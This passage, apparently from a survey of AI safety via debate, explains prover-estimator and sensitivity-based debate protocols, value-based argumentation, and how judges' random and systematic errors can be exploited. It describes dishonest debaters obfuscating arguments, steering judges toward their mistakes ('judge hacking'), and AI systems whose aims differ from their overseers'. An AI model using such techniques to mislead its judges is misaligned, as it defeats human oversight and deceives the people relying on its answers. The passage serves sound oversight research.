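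Completeness requires stability because a dishonest Bob can also exploit the fact that nobody expects him to find an error. Suppose all 100 sub-claims are true and Alice knows it. Bob can give the same estimates as before, saying that the claim is false and that each sub-claim is 99% likely to be true. Alice can prove any sub-claim, but this shows only that Bob's estimate was one percentage point too low, so her honest argument scores no higher than the obfuscated one did.

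In a *stable decomposition*, small errors in the sub-claims do not overturn the claim. The division into 100 sub-claims is unstable because an error of one percentage point in each can make a certainly true claim appear certainly false. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a stable decomposition. Everyone agrees that a statistical assumption is justified if most of the published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 out of 99 do. To deny the conclusion, Bob has to say that at least 17 of those 66 do not. If he spreads his doubts evenly across the 66, he must be wrong by about 26 percentage points on each, and Alice can expose an error of that size.

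### What the 2026 correction changed

Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected the paper in July 2026, changing how they measure Bob's errors. The original stability condition used the probability of each sub-claim given the answers to the earlier ones. The corrected condition uses the overall probability of each sub-claim and lets Bob link the errors in any way.

Small errors about individual papers can cast much more doubt on a conclusion if the papers fail together. Suppose Bob is wrong by 10 percentage points on each of 66 papers, and the conclusion is overturned if at least 17 fail. If he treats the papers as independent, the chance of that is about 0.02%. If he instead says there is a 10% chance that all 66 fail together, perhaps because they use the same faulty data, he is still wrong by 10 points on each paper, but the conclusion now has a 10% chance of being false. He can raise that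 chance the most, to 39%, by saying that the papers fail in random groups of exactly 17.

The conditional probabilities in these stories can be completely wrong. In the story about faulty data, Bob says that if the first paper fails, the second is certain to fail. But this matters only in the 10% of cases in which he says the first one fails, so Alice may have little chance to exploit it. The corrected condition covers such cases. It uses the factor by which Bob's errors can grow from the sub-claims to the claim, which is 3.9 in this example. The rewards must grow by at least the same factor from round to round, so that exposing Bob late in the debate outweighs anything he gained earlier.

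The protocol has other limits:

- Soundness holds on average over many questions, and Alice may still win with a false answer to a particular one.
- The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists but not how to find him. The procedure that constructs him uses the true answers, which nobody has. In practice, training would have to produce him, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.
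- Bob's work grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims in a round, because he has to consider every combination of answers. For 99 papers there are more than 10²⁹ combinations, so each round can have only a few sub-claims.
- Bob must know roughly what Alice knows. Irving says that if Alice is a much stronger model, she may be able to make arguments that Bob cannot defend against.

### Objecting that an argument is too sensitive

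Li and colleagues' 2026 protocol avoids most of these limits. Bob either objects that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors or picks a sub-claim for further debate, so he no longer has to estimate anything.

1. Alice divides her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Under a rule agreed in advance, such as a majority vote, her answers must imply her claim.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the result is above an agreed limit, Alice loses.
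3. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation.
4. They repeat these steps for the sub-claim he picked. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the last one.

Alice's claim is false if fewer than 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption. In that case, if she says that 66 support it, at least 17 of those must be errors. Without reading any of the papers first, Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17/66 chance of picking an error, which is slightly more than 1/4.

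If Alice says that only 50 papers support the assumption, a single error is enough to overturn her conclusion. Bob might check 49 of them, find nothing wrong, and still miss an error about the last one.

| Papers said to support the claim | Fewest errors if the claim is false | Chance that one random check finds an error | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | At least 50.5% | 2.0 |
| 66 | 17 | At least 25.8% | 3.9 |
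| 55 | 6 | At least 10.9% | 9.2 |
| 50 | 1 | At least 2% | 50 |

The last column gives the argument's *fractional block sensitivity*, *r*. A set of sub-claims is a sensitive block if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse her conclusion. Each sub-claim gets a weight of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The smallest possible total of all the weights is *r*.

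If Alice says that 66 papers support the claim, every sensitive block contains at least 17 of them. We can give each of the 66 a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 a weight of zero, so that every sensitive block has a weight of at least 1. These weights add up to 66/17, or about 3.9, which is the smallest possible total. If Alice says that 50 papers support the claim, each of the 50 is a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of 1, so *r* is 50. An argument that needs all of its 100 sub-claims to be true has an *r* of 100.

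Bob can also use the weights to choose a sub-claim, picking each with a probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, her wrong answers form a sensitive block, since correcting them would reverse the conclusion. That block has a weight of at least 1 out of a total of *r*, so Bob has at least a 1/*r* chance of picking a wrong answer. Errors can grow by the same factor *r* in the corrected version of prover-estimator debate, so the two protocols need the same kind of stability.

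### Three levels of evidence

Suppose each paper's support depends on 99 pieces of evidence, and each of those on 99 observations, again by majority vote. That makes 99³ = 970,299 observations at the bottom. If *r* is at most 4 at every level, Bob has at least a 1/4 chance of moving from one wrong answer to another each time he picks. The chance that he still has a wrong answer at the bottom, where a person can see that it is wrong, is at least 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/64.

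One debate will therefore usually miss the error, but the debaters can hold more debates. The chance that all *k* debates miss it is at most (63/64)^*k*, which falls below 1% when *k* is 293. So 293 human judgements, instead of almost a million, are enough to catch a false claim with 99% confidence.

If Alice's conclusion had the narrowest possible majority at every level, each debate might have only a 1 in 125,000 (50³) chance of catching her. The judge would need about 576,000 debates to reach 99% confidence. Under the agreed limit on *r*, Alice loses at once, so the judge doesn't have to run them.

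An honest Alice always wins if she can find a division that stays within the limit and can answer all the sub-claims. These guarantees hold for each individual question. Honesty is the best strategy for both debaters, whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, however, Bob's best strategy may depend on Alice's in a complicated way.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better. If an argument has *d* levels and a sensitivity of at least *r* at each, a judge needs on the order of *r*^*d* human judgements to check it reliably. If the judge asks for fewer, someone could reverse the conclusion by changing answers the judge will probably never see. This holds even if the judge can see every level of the argument and Bob helps honestly. In the example with 66 papers, any method that is right 99% of the time needs at least 58 judgements, so 293 is at most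 about five times the minimum.

The proof requires the questions at the bottom to be all different, since if they were the same question, one answer would settle them all. More importantly, it requires human judgement to be a *black box*, meaning one can ask a person a question but cannot use any knowledge of how people reach their answers. Adi Shamir's method for checking a single debater, mentioned in the previous section, depends on looking inside the final check. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could do this with human judgement, but they leave open whether a weaker assumption would allow better protocols.

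### True claims that these protocols reject

Doubly-efficient debate rejects a true claim if Alice cannot write out the full argument for it. The other two protocols let her leave most of the argument unwritten. But they give her little or nothing for a true claim if every argument she can find depends on many sub-claims all being true, or on a narrow majority. For example, if exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, Alice loses even though the assumption is justified under the agreed rule.

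Alice must also know whether her own sub-claims are true, and no rule for choosing among sub-claims will help her if she doesn't. For example, a model that learned a language only from texts in that language might translate it correctly but be unable to answer the smaller questions that would justify the translation to a person.

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, say that stability is necessary for usefulness but not for safety, because a liar cannot gain from an unstable argument. Barnes replied that this does not solve the problem in the examples where she first found it. She already accepted that a judge could stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but the difficulty was to do this without also ignoring honest arguments. A protocol that requires stability rules out any proof that needs every step to be correct.

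Brown-Cohen and Irving hoped that independent evidence would make more arguments stable. Suppose a contract has 100 clauses and is safe to sign only if none of them contains a loophole. Nine lawyers check each clause and take a majority vote. If each lawyer is independently right 95% of the time, the chance that all 100 votes are correct is about 99.7%, compared with 0.6% if one lawyer checks each clause. Their 2025 proof that such votes produce stable arguments used the original stability condition. Under the corrected one, which lets errors occur together, the votes do not help. Five mistaken lawyers on one clause are enough to reverse the conclusion, and the votes raise *r* from 100 to 180. The 99.7% figure also assumes that the lawyers are independent, which the protocol cannot check. If they all learned the same mistake in law school, a vote of nine may be little more reliable than one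 lawyer's judgment.

Li and colleagues defend rejecting sensitive arguments. They say we should be very suspicious of an argument that could collapse if any single piece of evidence failed and that also relies on fuzzy human judgement at each step. Scientists take a similar precaution when they combine the results of many studies, leaving out one study at a time to see whether the conclusion changes.

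The arithmetic supports them when the steps are uncertain, because the chance of an error grows with each step, as it did with each component of the ten-component AI system. If 100 independent steps are each 99% likely to be correct, the chance that all of them are correct is only 37%. People are rarely more than 99% reliable on questions like whether a study has a clear flaw, so even if Alice's claim is true, she has not given the judge a good reason to believe it.

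Long mathematical proofs are just as fragile, since one bad step can ruin a 10,000-step proof, yet people rightly trust many of them. A proof checker such as Lean can check every step and practically never accepts a bad one. The lower bound does not apply to such a proof because the rules for checking it are completely known. Proofs that only people have checked deserve less trust, and Barnes and Christiano point out that mathematicians have believed some incorrect ones for years.

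Fragility may also do no harm when the steps depend on human judgement, provided there are few enough for Bob to check them all. For example, Bob can read all 100 clauses of the contract and point to the worst, as in doubly-efficient debate, so the judge has to consider only that one. It is therefore reasonable to distrust an argument that is fragile, depends on human judgement and is too long for Bob to check in full. Rejecting such an argument does not show that its conclusion is false, just as failing to meet a burden of proof usually does not.

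Some true claims may have only fragile arguments. Barnes suggests that such claims may be rare, or that someone may find a protocol that detects when debaters could find a flaw if there were one. A mathematician can often tell quickly whether a proposed lemma is true, so her failure to find a fault in a long proof is good evidence that it has none, but her failure to find a factor of RSA-2048 is hardly evidence that it is prime. A judge who could tell these cases apart could accept many fragile arguments, but none of the three protocols lets the judge distinguish them.

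## Questions of value and philosophy

The protocols in the previous section all end with a person judging a small claim, and they assume that the person's answer can be right or wrong. Some disputes may contain no such claim. In *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003), Bench-Capon gives the example of a debate about taxes. One side wants to raise them to promote equality, and the other wants to lower them to promote enterprise. Both sides agree that each policy would achieve its aim and that equality and enterprise are both good, so they disagree only about which matters more.

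Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Value-based Argumentation*, explain disagreements about what to do with an idea from the philosopher John Searle. Beliefs about the past and present have to fit the world, and because there is only one world, questions of fact have a right answer. When people decide what to do, they try to make the world fit their desires. Searle therefore expected perfectly rational people with perfect information to go on disagreeing, since their values may differ and each set of values may be rationally acceptable.

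### Ranking the values

Bench-Capon adds values to Dung's argumentation frameworks. Each argument promotes one value, such as life or property, and an *audience* is a ranking of the values. An attack fails for an audience if the attacked argument promotes a higher-ranked value than the attacker does. Otherwise it succeeds, so attacks between arguments that promote the same value always succeed. To find out what an audience should accept, one deletes the failed attacks and evaluates the result as an ordinary Dung framework.

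Bench-Capon's main example is a case that the legal philosophers Jules Coleman and George Christie had discussed. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own. He rushes to the house of Carla, another diabetic, who is not home, and uses some of her insulin. Was he justified, and does he owe her compensation?

- A: Hal was justified, because a person may use someone else's property to save a life. (Life)
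- B: It is wrong to infringe other people's property rights. (Property)
- C: If Hal compensates Carla, he has not infringed her rights. (Property)
- D: Hal may take the insulin even if he is too poor to pay for it, because nobody should die of poverty. (Life)

Christie uses D to argue that Hal owes nothing even if he can afford to pay. The graph is the same chain as in the Tweety example, D → C → B → A. Without values, the grounded extension would again be {B, D} and Hal would not have been justified, but adding values makes the result depend on how they are ranked.

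| | Life ranks higher | Property ranks higher |
|---|---|---|
| D's attack on C | Succeeds | Fails |
| C's attack on B | Would succeed, but D has defeated C | Succeeds |
| B's attack on A | Fails | Would succeed, but C has defeated B |
| Accepted arguments | A, B, D | A, C, D |

Hal was justified on either ranking, though for different reasons. If life ranks higher, A simply outranks B. If property ranks higher, A needs C to defeat B, so Hal has to pay. Bench-Capon calls an argument *objectively acceptable* if every audience accepts it, as with A and D, and *subjectively acceptable* if at least one does. B and C are only subjectively acceptable. ("Objectively" does not mean that A is true, only that nobody can reject it by reordering these two values.)

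A ranking of values also breaks many cycles of attacks. If the arguments in a cycle promote at least two values and the audience ranks those values, at least one argument attacks another that promotes a higher-ranked value, and that attack fails. An audience therefore has exactly one preferred extension unless the framework contains a cycle in which every argument promotes the same value. For a single audience, a computer can find this extension in polynomial time. Considering all audiences is harder, because ten values have more than 3.6 million rankings. Atkinson and Bench-Capon report that deciding whether an argument is subjectively acceptable is NP-complete, and that deciding whether it is objectively acceptable is coNP-complete.

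### Where facts come in

A new argument can defeat Hal's justification. Suppose someone adds F, the argument that Hal endangered Carla's life by taking her insulin. F promotes life and attacks A. C attacks F, on the ground that Carla is in no danger if Hal compensates her properly. If life ranks above property, C cannot defeat F, and F defeats A. If property ranks higher, C defeats both F and B, so A stands, even though A is an argument about saving a life.

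In the usual version of the story, however, Hal first checks that Carla has plenty of insulin. Bench-Capon treats fact as a value that every audience must rank highest, because ranking another value above it would be wishful thinking. The fact that Carla has plenty therefore defeats F on either ranking, and every audience accepts A again.

If the two sides dispute how much insulin Carla had, their factual arguments attack each other, and ranking life against property cannot decide between them. Bench-Capon recommends resolving such disputes before trying to persuade anyone about values. If a factual debate establishes that Carla had plenty of insulin, it also settles whether Hal was justified, given these arguments, even for people who will never agree on how to rank life and property.

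### What follows from a ranking

Suppose a judge thinks that life matters more than property and also that Hal must compensate Carla. Given these arguments, she cannot consistently hold both views, because D defeats C on her ranking. She can change the ranking, give up the demand for compensation, or look for another argument. Bench-Capon points out that another argument from property could not defeat D, so she would need one that promotes life. She can learn all this from a debate, but the debate does not settle which of the three she should do.

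Atkinson and Bench-Capon note that in a persuasion dialogue, the listener's ranking of values determines what counts as a good argument. A speaker may have to put aside the argument that convinced her and find one that suits her listener. People who deliberate together instead look for a ranking they can all accept.

In AI safety via debate, as in persuasion, the verdict depends on the judge's values. If one judge puts enterprise first and another puts equality first, they should reach opposite verdicts on the same debate about taxes, and neither has made a mistake. Agents trained with judges who prefer enterprise will learn to recommend tax cuts. Giovannelli and Kent found this dependence in experiments with a language model as adjudicator.

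Courts deal with the problem by giving judges the authority to choose. Atkinson and Bench-Capon report that the US Supreme Court decided almost a fifth of the cases it heard between 2000 and 2018 by five votes to four. They argue that when precedent leaves a case open, judges choose the outcome that better promotes the purposes of the law. The majority prevails, in their view, because a properly appointed court should reflect the values of its society. The decision settles the case, but it doesn't show that the four dissenting judges reasoned badly.

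The model simplifies by letting each argument promote only one value, though *Preference based argumentation* extends it to allow several. A strict ranking of values also ignores amounts, so if life ranks above property, a tiny risk to one life outweighs the destruction of a thousand houses. Putting numbers on the values avoids this, but people can still disagree about the numbers, as the two judges in the section on burden of proof did about the harm of releasing an unsafe AI system.

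Ignoring failed attacks can also lead someone to accept incompatible arguments. Atkinson and Bench-Capon give the example of Sarah, who can afford a new car or a holiday but not both. If she prefers the holiday, the car argument's attack on the holiday argument fails. If that is the only attack in the framework, neither argument is defeated and she accepts both. Adding an attack from the holiday argument on the car argument fixes this case. *Repairing Preference-Based Argumentation Frameworks* criticises value-based frameworks and two related models for returning unintended results, and proposes a replacement.

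### Arguing about the ranking

One can reply that people do argue about rankings, and sometimes change them. Modgil, in *Reasoning about preferences in argumentation frameworks* (2009), extends Dung's theory to allow for this. An argument can claim that one argument is preferable to another, which cancels the weaker one's attack on the stronger. A later paper, Modgil's *Towards a General Framework for Dialogues that Accommodate Reasoning About Preferences*, gives this example:

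1. The proponent says that London will be dry today, because CNN forecast sunshine.
2. The opponent says that it will be wet, because the BBC forecast rain.
3. The proponent says that CNN's forecasts are statistically more accurate.
4. The opponent says that the BBC is more trustworthy.
5. The proponent says that statistics are a more rigorous basis for comparison than instincts about trust.

Steps 3 and 4 make opposite claims about which forecast to prefer, so they attack each other. Step 5 cancels step 4's attack on step 3. The preference for CNN therefore stands, and so does CNN's forecast.

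Modgil and Bench-Capon, in *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation*, treat values in the same way. "Life outranks property" and "property outranks life" become arguments that attack each other. They also adapt a dialogue game to the new framework, and in it a player can sometimes win without committing herself to a ranking. Applied to Hal, the game goes roughly like this:

1. The proponent claims that Hal was justified.
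2. The opponent says that B, the argument about property rights, defeats this claim.
3. The proponent replies that life outranks property, in which case B's attack fails.
4. The opponent's only answer is that property outranks life.
5. The proponent withdraws her ranking and says that C, the argument about compensation, defeats B.
6. The opponent would like to use D against C, but D's attack fails on the ranking he has just given. He loses.

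This works because A is objectively acceptable. If the proponent instead claims that B holds, she has to assume that life outranks property, which the opponent does not have to accept.

Modgil and Bench-Capon also allow the players to argue about the choice of audience, and about preferences between the arguments for different audiences. Each step adds a level to the framework. If the number of levels is finite, there are no further arguments about which top-level arguments to prefer, so two that attack each other remain tied. When Modgil and Bench-Capon include an argument for every possible audience and add nothing else, each audience again gets its own preferred extension.

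Arguing about the ranking therefore moves the dispute to a higher question, which can help because people may agree more about that question than about the lower one. In the weather example, anyone who accepts statistics as the test can look up the two broadcasters' records. In Hal's case, the proponent might ask whether her opponent would let a child drown rather than take a neighbour's boat. If he would take the boat, he has a reason to put life first. But he can also reply that the boat comes back undamaged and the insulin does not, or accept that the child should drown. Argument can make a ranking harder to hold, but he does not contradict himself if he accepts the consequences.

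Modgil and Bench-Capon add, again following Searle, that people more often form preferences through practical reasoning than start with them. Someone who has never thought about life and property may rank them only while arguing about Hal. Debate can therefore help people work out what they value, but it also lets a skilled debater influence the result, for example by choosing which case people consider first.

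### When people have no agreed test

Philosophical questions can be hard in another way. In Newcomb's problem, which philosophers have argued about since the 1960s, a very reliable predictor offers you two boxes. The open one contains $1,000. The closed one contains $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. You may take the closed box or both.

Some philosophers would take only the closed box, because people who do so nearly always leave with a million dollars. Others would take both, because the predictor has already filled the boxes and taking both always yields $1,000 more than taking one. Both camps agree about the facts and want more money. An experiment would not help, since both expect the people who take one box to end up richer. They disagree about whether this makes taking one box the rational choice. A judge who hears them debate can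 decide the last step only by which principle seems more convincing.

This difficulty came up in the comments on *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a 2025 post by the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute. The post's proposal excludes questions that involve value judgements and assumes that human judgements reward correct answers reliably enough. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on decision theory, questioned this assumption, and Geoffrey Irving, first author of the 2018 debate proposal, replied.

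Dai worried that debates would confront people with types of question they had never considered. He said that people seem to deal with unfamiliar questions by doing philosophy, which is very slow, so a judge without enough time might give a confused answer. Irving broadly agreed. He hoped to find protocols that report uncertainty when the questions differ too much from those people usually answer correctly. He also suggested formalising parts of a subject so that code and proofs could replace some human judgements, though he conceded that this might be difficult for the philosophical parts.

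Dai answered that nobody can quickly become confident that such a formalisation is correct. He gave the examples of decision theory, the study of rational choice, and Solomonoff induction, which had both looked good but turned out to be flawed. Solomonoff induction is a mathematical method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. He knew of no formal solution to a philosophical problem that had held up over time.

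Irving thought that both examples had held up in the way Newtonian physics has, which is wrong but works across a large range of cases. Dai replied that we cannot say exactly where the philosophical theories work, and that an AI system that answered every physics question with Newton's theory would be disastrous, especially if it had adversaries. He added that philosophy seems to depend on the path people take. Philosophers in rival traditions are confident in their own positions, and other philosophers rarely persuade them to change. Dai hoped that people could still make progress if left to themselves, but thought the process was too fragile to withstand much outside pressure.

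In his last long reply, Irving argued that debate may not need to find the correct theory. It might be enough for the debaters to show that a question lies outside the range in which people have tested their current theory. He pointed out that the limits of Newtonian physics appeared long before relativity and quantum theory replaced it. People would have to leave some questions unanswered, and Irving acknowledged that this is acceptable only if they can do without the answers. If they need the correct theory in order to survive a contest between AI systems, he conceded, they will lose. Dai still thought the situation in decision theory was much more confusing than Irving's comparison implied.

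Irving's proposal would let a debate end with a justified claim of ignorance, but the comparison with physics is weaker than it looks. Astronomers knew by 1859 that Mercury's orbit did not match Newton's theory, because they could measure the orbit. A theory of rational choice fails when it recommends something that seems irrational, and people disagree about what seems irrational. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the choice that one camp cites as a counterexample to a theory is the choice the other camp considers correct. A debate can show that a theory has led to disputed results in similar cases, which is a reason for caution, but it may not be able to show that the theory failed in those cases.

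Another safety researcher in the discussion objected to grouping all these questions together. He argued that some have a true answer that takes a lot of computation to find, and that these arise in technical subjects as well as in philosophy. Others have no true answer, and people settle them by weighing their intuitions and making a choice. He put ethics and decision theory in this second group. He thought that choosing well is important but has nothing to do with whether debate works technically. If he is right about ethics, a verdict on an ethical question is a record of what the judge chose, though many philosophers think it could mean more.

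### What a verdict would mean

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Constructivists hold that the right answer to a moral question is the one a suitable procedure would produce, such as an argument among informed and impartial people with unlimited time. On both views, a debate can reach the wrong verdict, but they disagree about what would make it wrong.

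To a moral realist, the verdict is evidence, and its strength depends on how reliable the judge's moral intuitions are. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, by Dale and Saad, discusses arguments that cast doubt on their reliability. According to these arguments, natural selection favoured moral beliefs that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not the beliefs were true. If moral truths are independent of us, it would be a coincidence if our beliefs matched them. A debate can remove inconsistencies from those beliefs but has to start from them, so even a debate of unlimited length could end in unanimous agreement on a false answer.

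A constructivist can treat the verdict as an estimate of the ideal procedure's result. This fits Irving's description of debate as a shortcut through an enormous computation, in which one would follow every branch of an argument instead of letting the debaters choose one. The UK AISI post gives an example of such a computation, in which one would split a question into sub-claims in every possible way, pursue each as far as it goes, and ask human judges at every end point. If this is the right ideal, a debate goes wrong when its verdict differs from the full computation's result. But Irving asks separately whether the full computation is itself safe, and says that systematic bias in the human judgements could spoil it.

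For centuries, many educated people defended slavery. A realist can say that they were wrong and would have been wrong even if they had won every argument. A constructivist has to say that their debates fell short of the ideal, for instance because enslaved people had no part in them.

Dai's point about path dependence is a particular problem for constructivists. If the same people would reach different conclusions after hearing equally good arguments in a different order, the ideal procedure has no single outcome. One could then count a moral question as settled only if every reasonable order leads to the same answer, much as Bench-Capon looks for arguments that survive every ranking of values. A verdict on any other question would be only the result of one order. For a realist, path dependence does not affect the truth, but it is a reason to trust the verdict less.

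People may have to act before they know which of these views is correct. Dale and Saad argue for a parliamentary approach to aligning AI systems. In a moral parliament, as philosophers usually describe it, each moral theory has delegates in proportion to how plausible it is. The delegates bargain and vote to reach a compromise that people can act on without first agreeing on a theory. People still have to decide how many delegates each theory gets, and they may disagree about that for the same reasons they disagreed about the ranking.

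## Judges who make mistakes

Disputes over values may have no right answer, but many other questions do, and a judge can still get those wrong. In the debate about the primes up to 128, Alice could win every time with a false count, just because the judge thought 91 was prime. More judges would not have stopped her if they had all made the same mistake.

### Random and systematic errors

A random error is one the judge would probably not repeat. Suppose a judge gets a certain question right 70% of the time, and her mistakes come from passing causes such as tiredness. If three such judges vote independently, the majority is right 78% of the time, and with eleven judges this rises to 92%. The idea goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785, and *When consensus acquits* mentions later theorists who asked when jurors have a reason to vote as they really think.

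A systematic error has a lasting cause, such as a false belief or a habit of trusting confident speakers. If 70% of people get a question wrong, a majority vote is more likely to be wrong than a single judge. One judge is right 30% of the time, a majority of three 22%, and a majority of eleven 8%. UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists limited attention, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the possible sources of systematic error in the human judgements that train AI systems.

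Most panels fall somewhere in between, because their members share some mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, gives a formula for this. If each of *K* judges is wrong with probability *ε*, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is *ρ*, the variance of the panel's error is

*ε*(1 − *ε*) × [1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*] / *K*.

When the judges' errors are independent, their correlation *ρ* is 0, and the variance of the average error keeps shrinking as more judges join. When *ρ* is 0.5, nine judges reduce the variance only as much as 1.8 independent judges would, and no number of judges can reduce it more than two independent ones would. When *ρ* is 1, extra judges don't reduce it at all.

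In the study's own tests, the best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, just 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge. Using models from different companies may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which one model had made a confident mistake. The median verdict of three language models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, was the same wrong answer in 82 of them. (Some of the labels that the study counted as correct may themselves have been wrong.)

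### Allowing for errors that nobody can locate

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Irving proposes a way for debate to tolerate systematic errors. Irving assumes that people are wrong about at most a small fraction *ε* of questions, but that nobody knows which ones, and adds a rule to the debate. Bob, who is trying to refute Alice, picks up to a fraction *ε* of the questions. If the debate reaches one of them, Bob may replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.

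If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if her argument survives every set of questions Bob could pick. He could pick exactly the questions the judge gets wrong, and correct them. So if Alice can win whatever Bob does, she could also win before a judge who made no mistakes, and her claim is true.

Suppose the judge is wrong only about 91, and Bob may override one answer out of 128. If Alice claims that there are 32 primes, Bob overrides the answer about 91 and wins. Alice can't prove the true count of 31 either, because the judge counts 32 and Bob can leave that count unchanged. She can still prove the less precise claim that there are between 31 and 33 primes, since this holds whichever answer Bob changes.

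A judge's mistakes do much more harm when a claim depends on only a few judgements. A commenter on Irving's post imagined a debate about whether one particular computer program ever halts. Bob could override the judge's answer to every question involving that program, because those questions would be a tiny fraction of all possible questions. Alice would then find it very hard to win unless she could prove the answer without the judge's help.

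Irving points out that the assumption is incomplete until someone says which questions the fraction refers to. A judge may be right about nearly all the questions people normally ask, while the debaters steer every debate toward the ones he gets wrong. In the prime example, Alice always leads the debate to 91, so the judge is wrong about every question he has to answer.

Another difficulty is that Bob's list of questions may be far too long to write down. Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, and asking Cliff about each question as it comes up. One can then test Cliff on random questions to check that he does not reject too many. But Cliff would have to plan for the whole debate in advance, which could be very hard.

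The same commenter asked how anyone could measure *ε* when there are no correct answers to compare with people's judgements. The reply was that a team of experts with more time can sometimes supply better answers. When that isn't possible, one could raise *ε* until the system stops making progress on its task, then lower it slightly. This finds roughly the largest *ε* at which the system still makes progress, which may give less protection than people need.

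### Juries with different weaknesses

A jury might catch its members' systematic errors if those errors differ. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata argued on theoretical grounds in 2026 that diverse juries could make "judge hacking", the exploitation of a judge's errors, harder. They also predict that if the jurors share a bias, a majority vote will preserve the error and a larger jury will not help.

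Suppose one juror wrongly thinks that 91 is prime, a second thinks that 119 (7 × 17) is, and a third thinks that 87 (3 × 29) is. Alice could convince any one juror of a false count. But if they vote on each number, the majority is always right, so she can't hide an error in her count.

Alice can still look for a question that most of the jurors get wrong. If three jurors are each independently wrong about 1% of a million possible questions, the majority is wrong about roughly 300 of them. The jury's average accuracy is then excellent, but Alice may need to reach only one of those 300. With five jurors there would be about ten such questions, and with eleven there would probably be none. So even independent errors leave a small jury open to attack. For this reason, Carro and colleagues report, Voudouris, Witte and Akata think that a jury's accuracy on the worst claims debaters can reach is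 crucial.

### Debaters who have to learn what the judge accepts

Wrong verdicts do further damage when they are also the training signal. Lechner and colleagues study this in a model in which the debaters start with a list of possible judges and do not know which one they face. Each possible judge implies a right answer to every question. In each round:

1. The debaters receive a question.
2. The proposer predicts "yes" or "no".
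3. The proposer and the responder exchange arguments.
4. The judge gives a verdict.

Lechner and colleagues count the rounds in which the prediction is wrong. The debaters see only the verdicts, not this count or the right answers.

Suppose first that the debaters cooperate to make as few mistakes as possible, and that every verdict is correct. For each list of possible judges, Lechner and colleagues define the debate learning dimension, *d*, as the most mistakes that any sequence of questions can force on the best strategy without randomness.

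If *k* of the verdicts are wrong, then for every *d* there are lists of judges for which any strategy makes on the order of *d* × *k* mistakes. A strategy based on majority voting makes at most 16*kd* mistakes on average, so this lower bound is roughly tight.

In ordinary online learning, the learner sees the answer after each prediction. If *k* of those answers are wrong, the best known strategies make at most

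*k* + O(√(*kL*) + *L*)

mistakes, where *L* is the Littlestone dimension, which plays the same role as *d*. The O stands for a term that grows no faster than a fixed multiple of what is in the brackets. When *k* is large, *k* itself is the main part of the total. If 1% of the answers are wrong over a long enough period, the learner's error rate therefore approaches 1%. With 1% of verdicts wrong, debaters may have an error rate on the order of *d* times as high, and it may never come down. Roughly speaking, a wrong verdict can make them rule out the judge they actually face, and they have no answer key that would show them their mistake.

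In one of the paper's examples, every question has the same answer, so the debaters have only one thing to learn. For each question, however, one of the four possible debates leads to the wrong conclusion. Cooperating debaters with an otherwise reliable judge make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they continue. But if *k* verdicts are corrupted on average, every strategy can be forced to make at least 1.5*k* mistakes.

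Another problem is that a competing responder has no reason to try if it aims to minimise its worst-case losses, because an unbeatable proposer would win every round anyway. By this measure, a responder who agrees with everything looks no worse than a good one. In one example, this leaves the proposer wrong in at least a quarter of rounds on average. Lechner and colleagues fix the example by counting a responder's losses only in debates it could have won, which reduces the proposer's mistakes to an average of at most 1.5 in total.

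Even with this fix, competition can fail where cooperation succeeds. In another example, the debaters know that the answer to every numbered question is "no". For each of these questions, the proposer must also guess a password, either 0 or 1, and a wrong guess lets the responder choose the verdict. The judge always decides one further question correctly, but the debaters do not know its answer.

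Cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, because they say "no" to the numbered questions and learn the answer to the further question from the first verdict on it. Competing debaters try to limit their worst-case losses, but the passwords can make the proposer lose half its debates whatever it does. No strategy therefore has a better worst case than tossing a coin each time the further question comes up, so the rule of limiting worst-case losses allows the proposer to be wrong half the time indefinitely.

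A system that gained from every win would probably learn the answer anyway, so the example shows a weakness in the guarantee more than a likely outcome of training. Cooperation also depends on both debaters aiming for the right answer. AI safety via debate uses opponents because a system may have a different aim.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a cooperative format in which two AI advisers resolved their disagreement step by step instead of debating it. This improved results by 6.3% on average with the weakest judge, but made them 3.7% and 2.8% worse with stronger ones. The paper suggests that a weak judge finds it easier to check an agreed solution than to decide between two sophisticated arguments. The comparison used only one pair of advisers.

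### Human judges

In the early experiments, the debaters had information that the judge lacked. Julian Michael and colleagues used this setup in 2023, as did *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), in which judges answered questions about a science-fiction story that only the debaters could read. Debate helped, but some of the benefit may have come from hearing passages of the story. More recent studies have tested whether debate can correct people who start with a mistaken belief.

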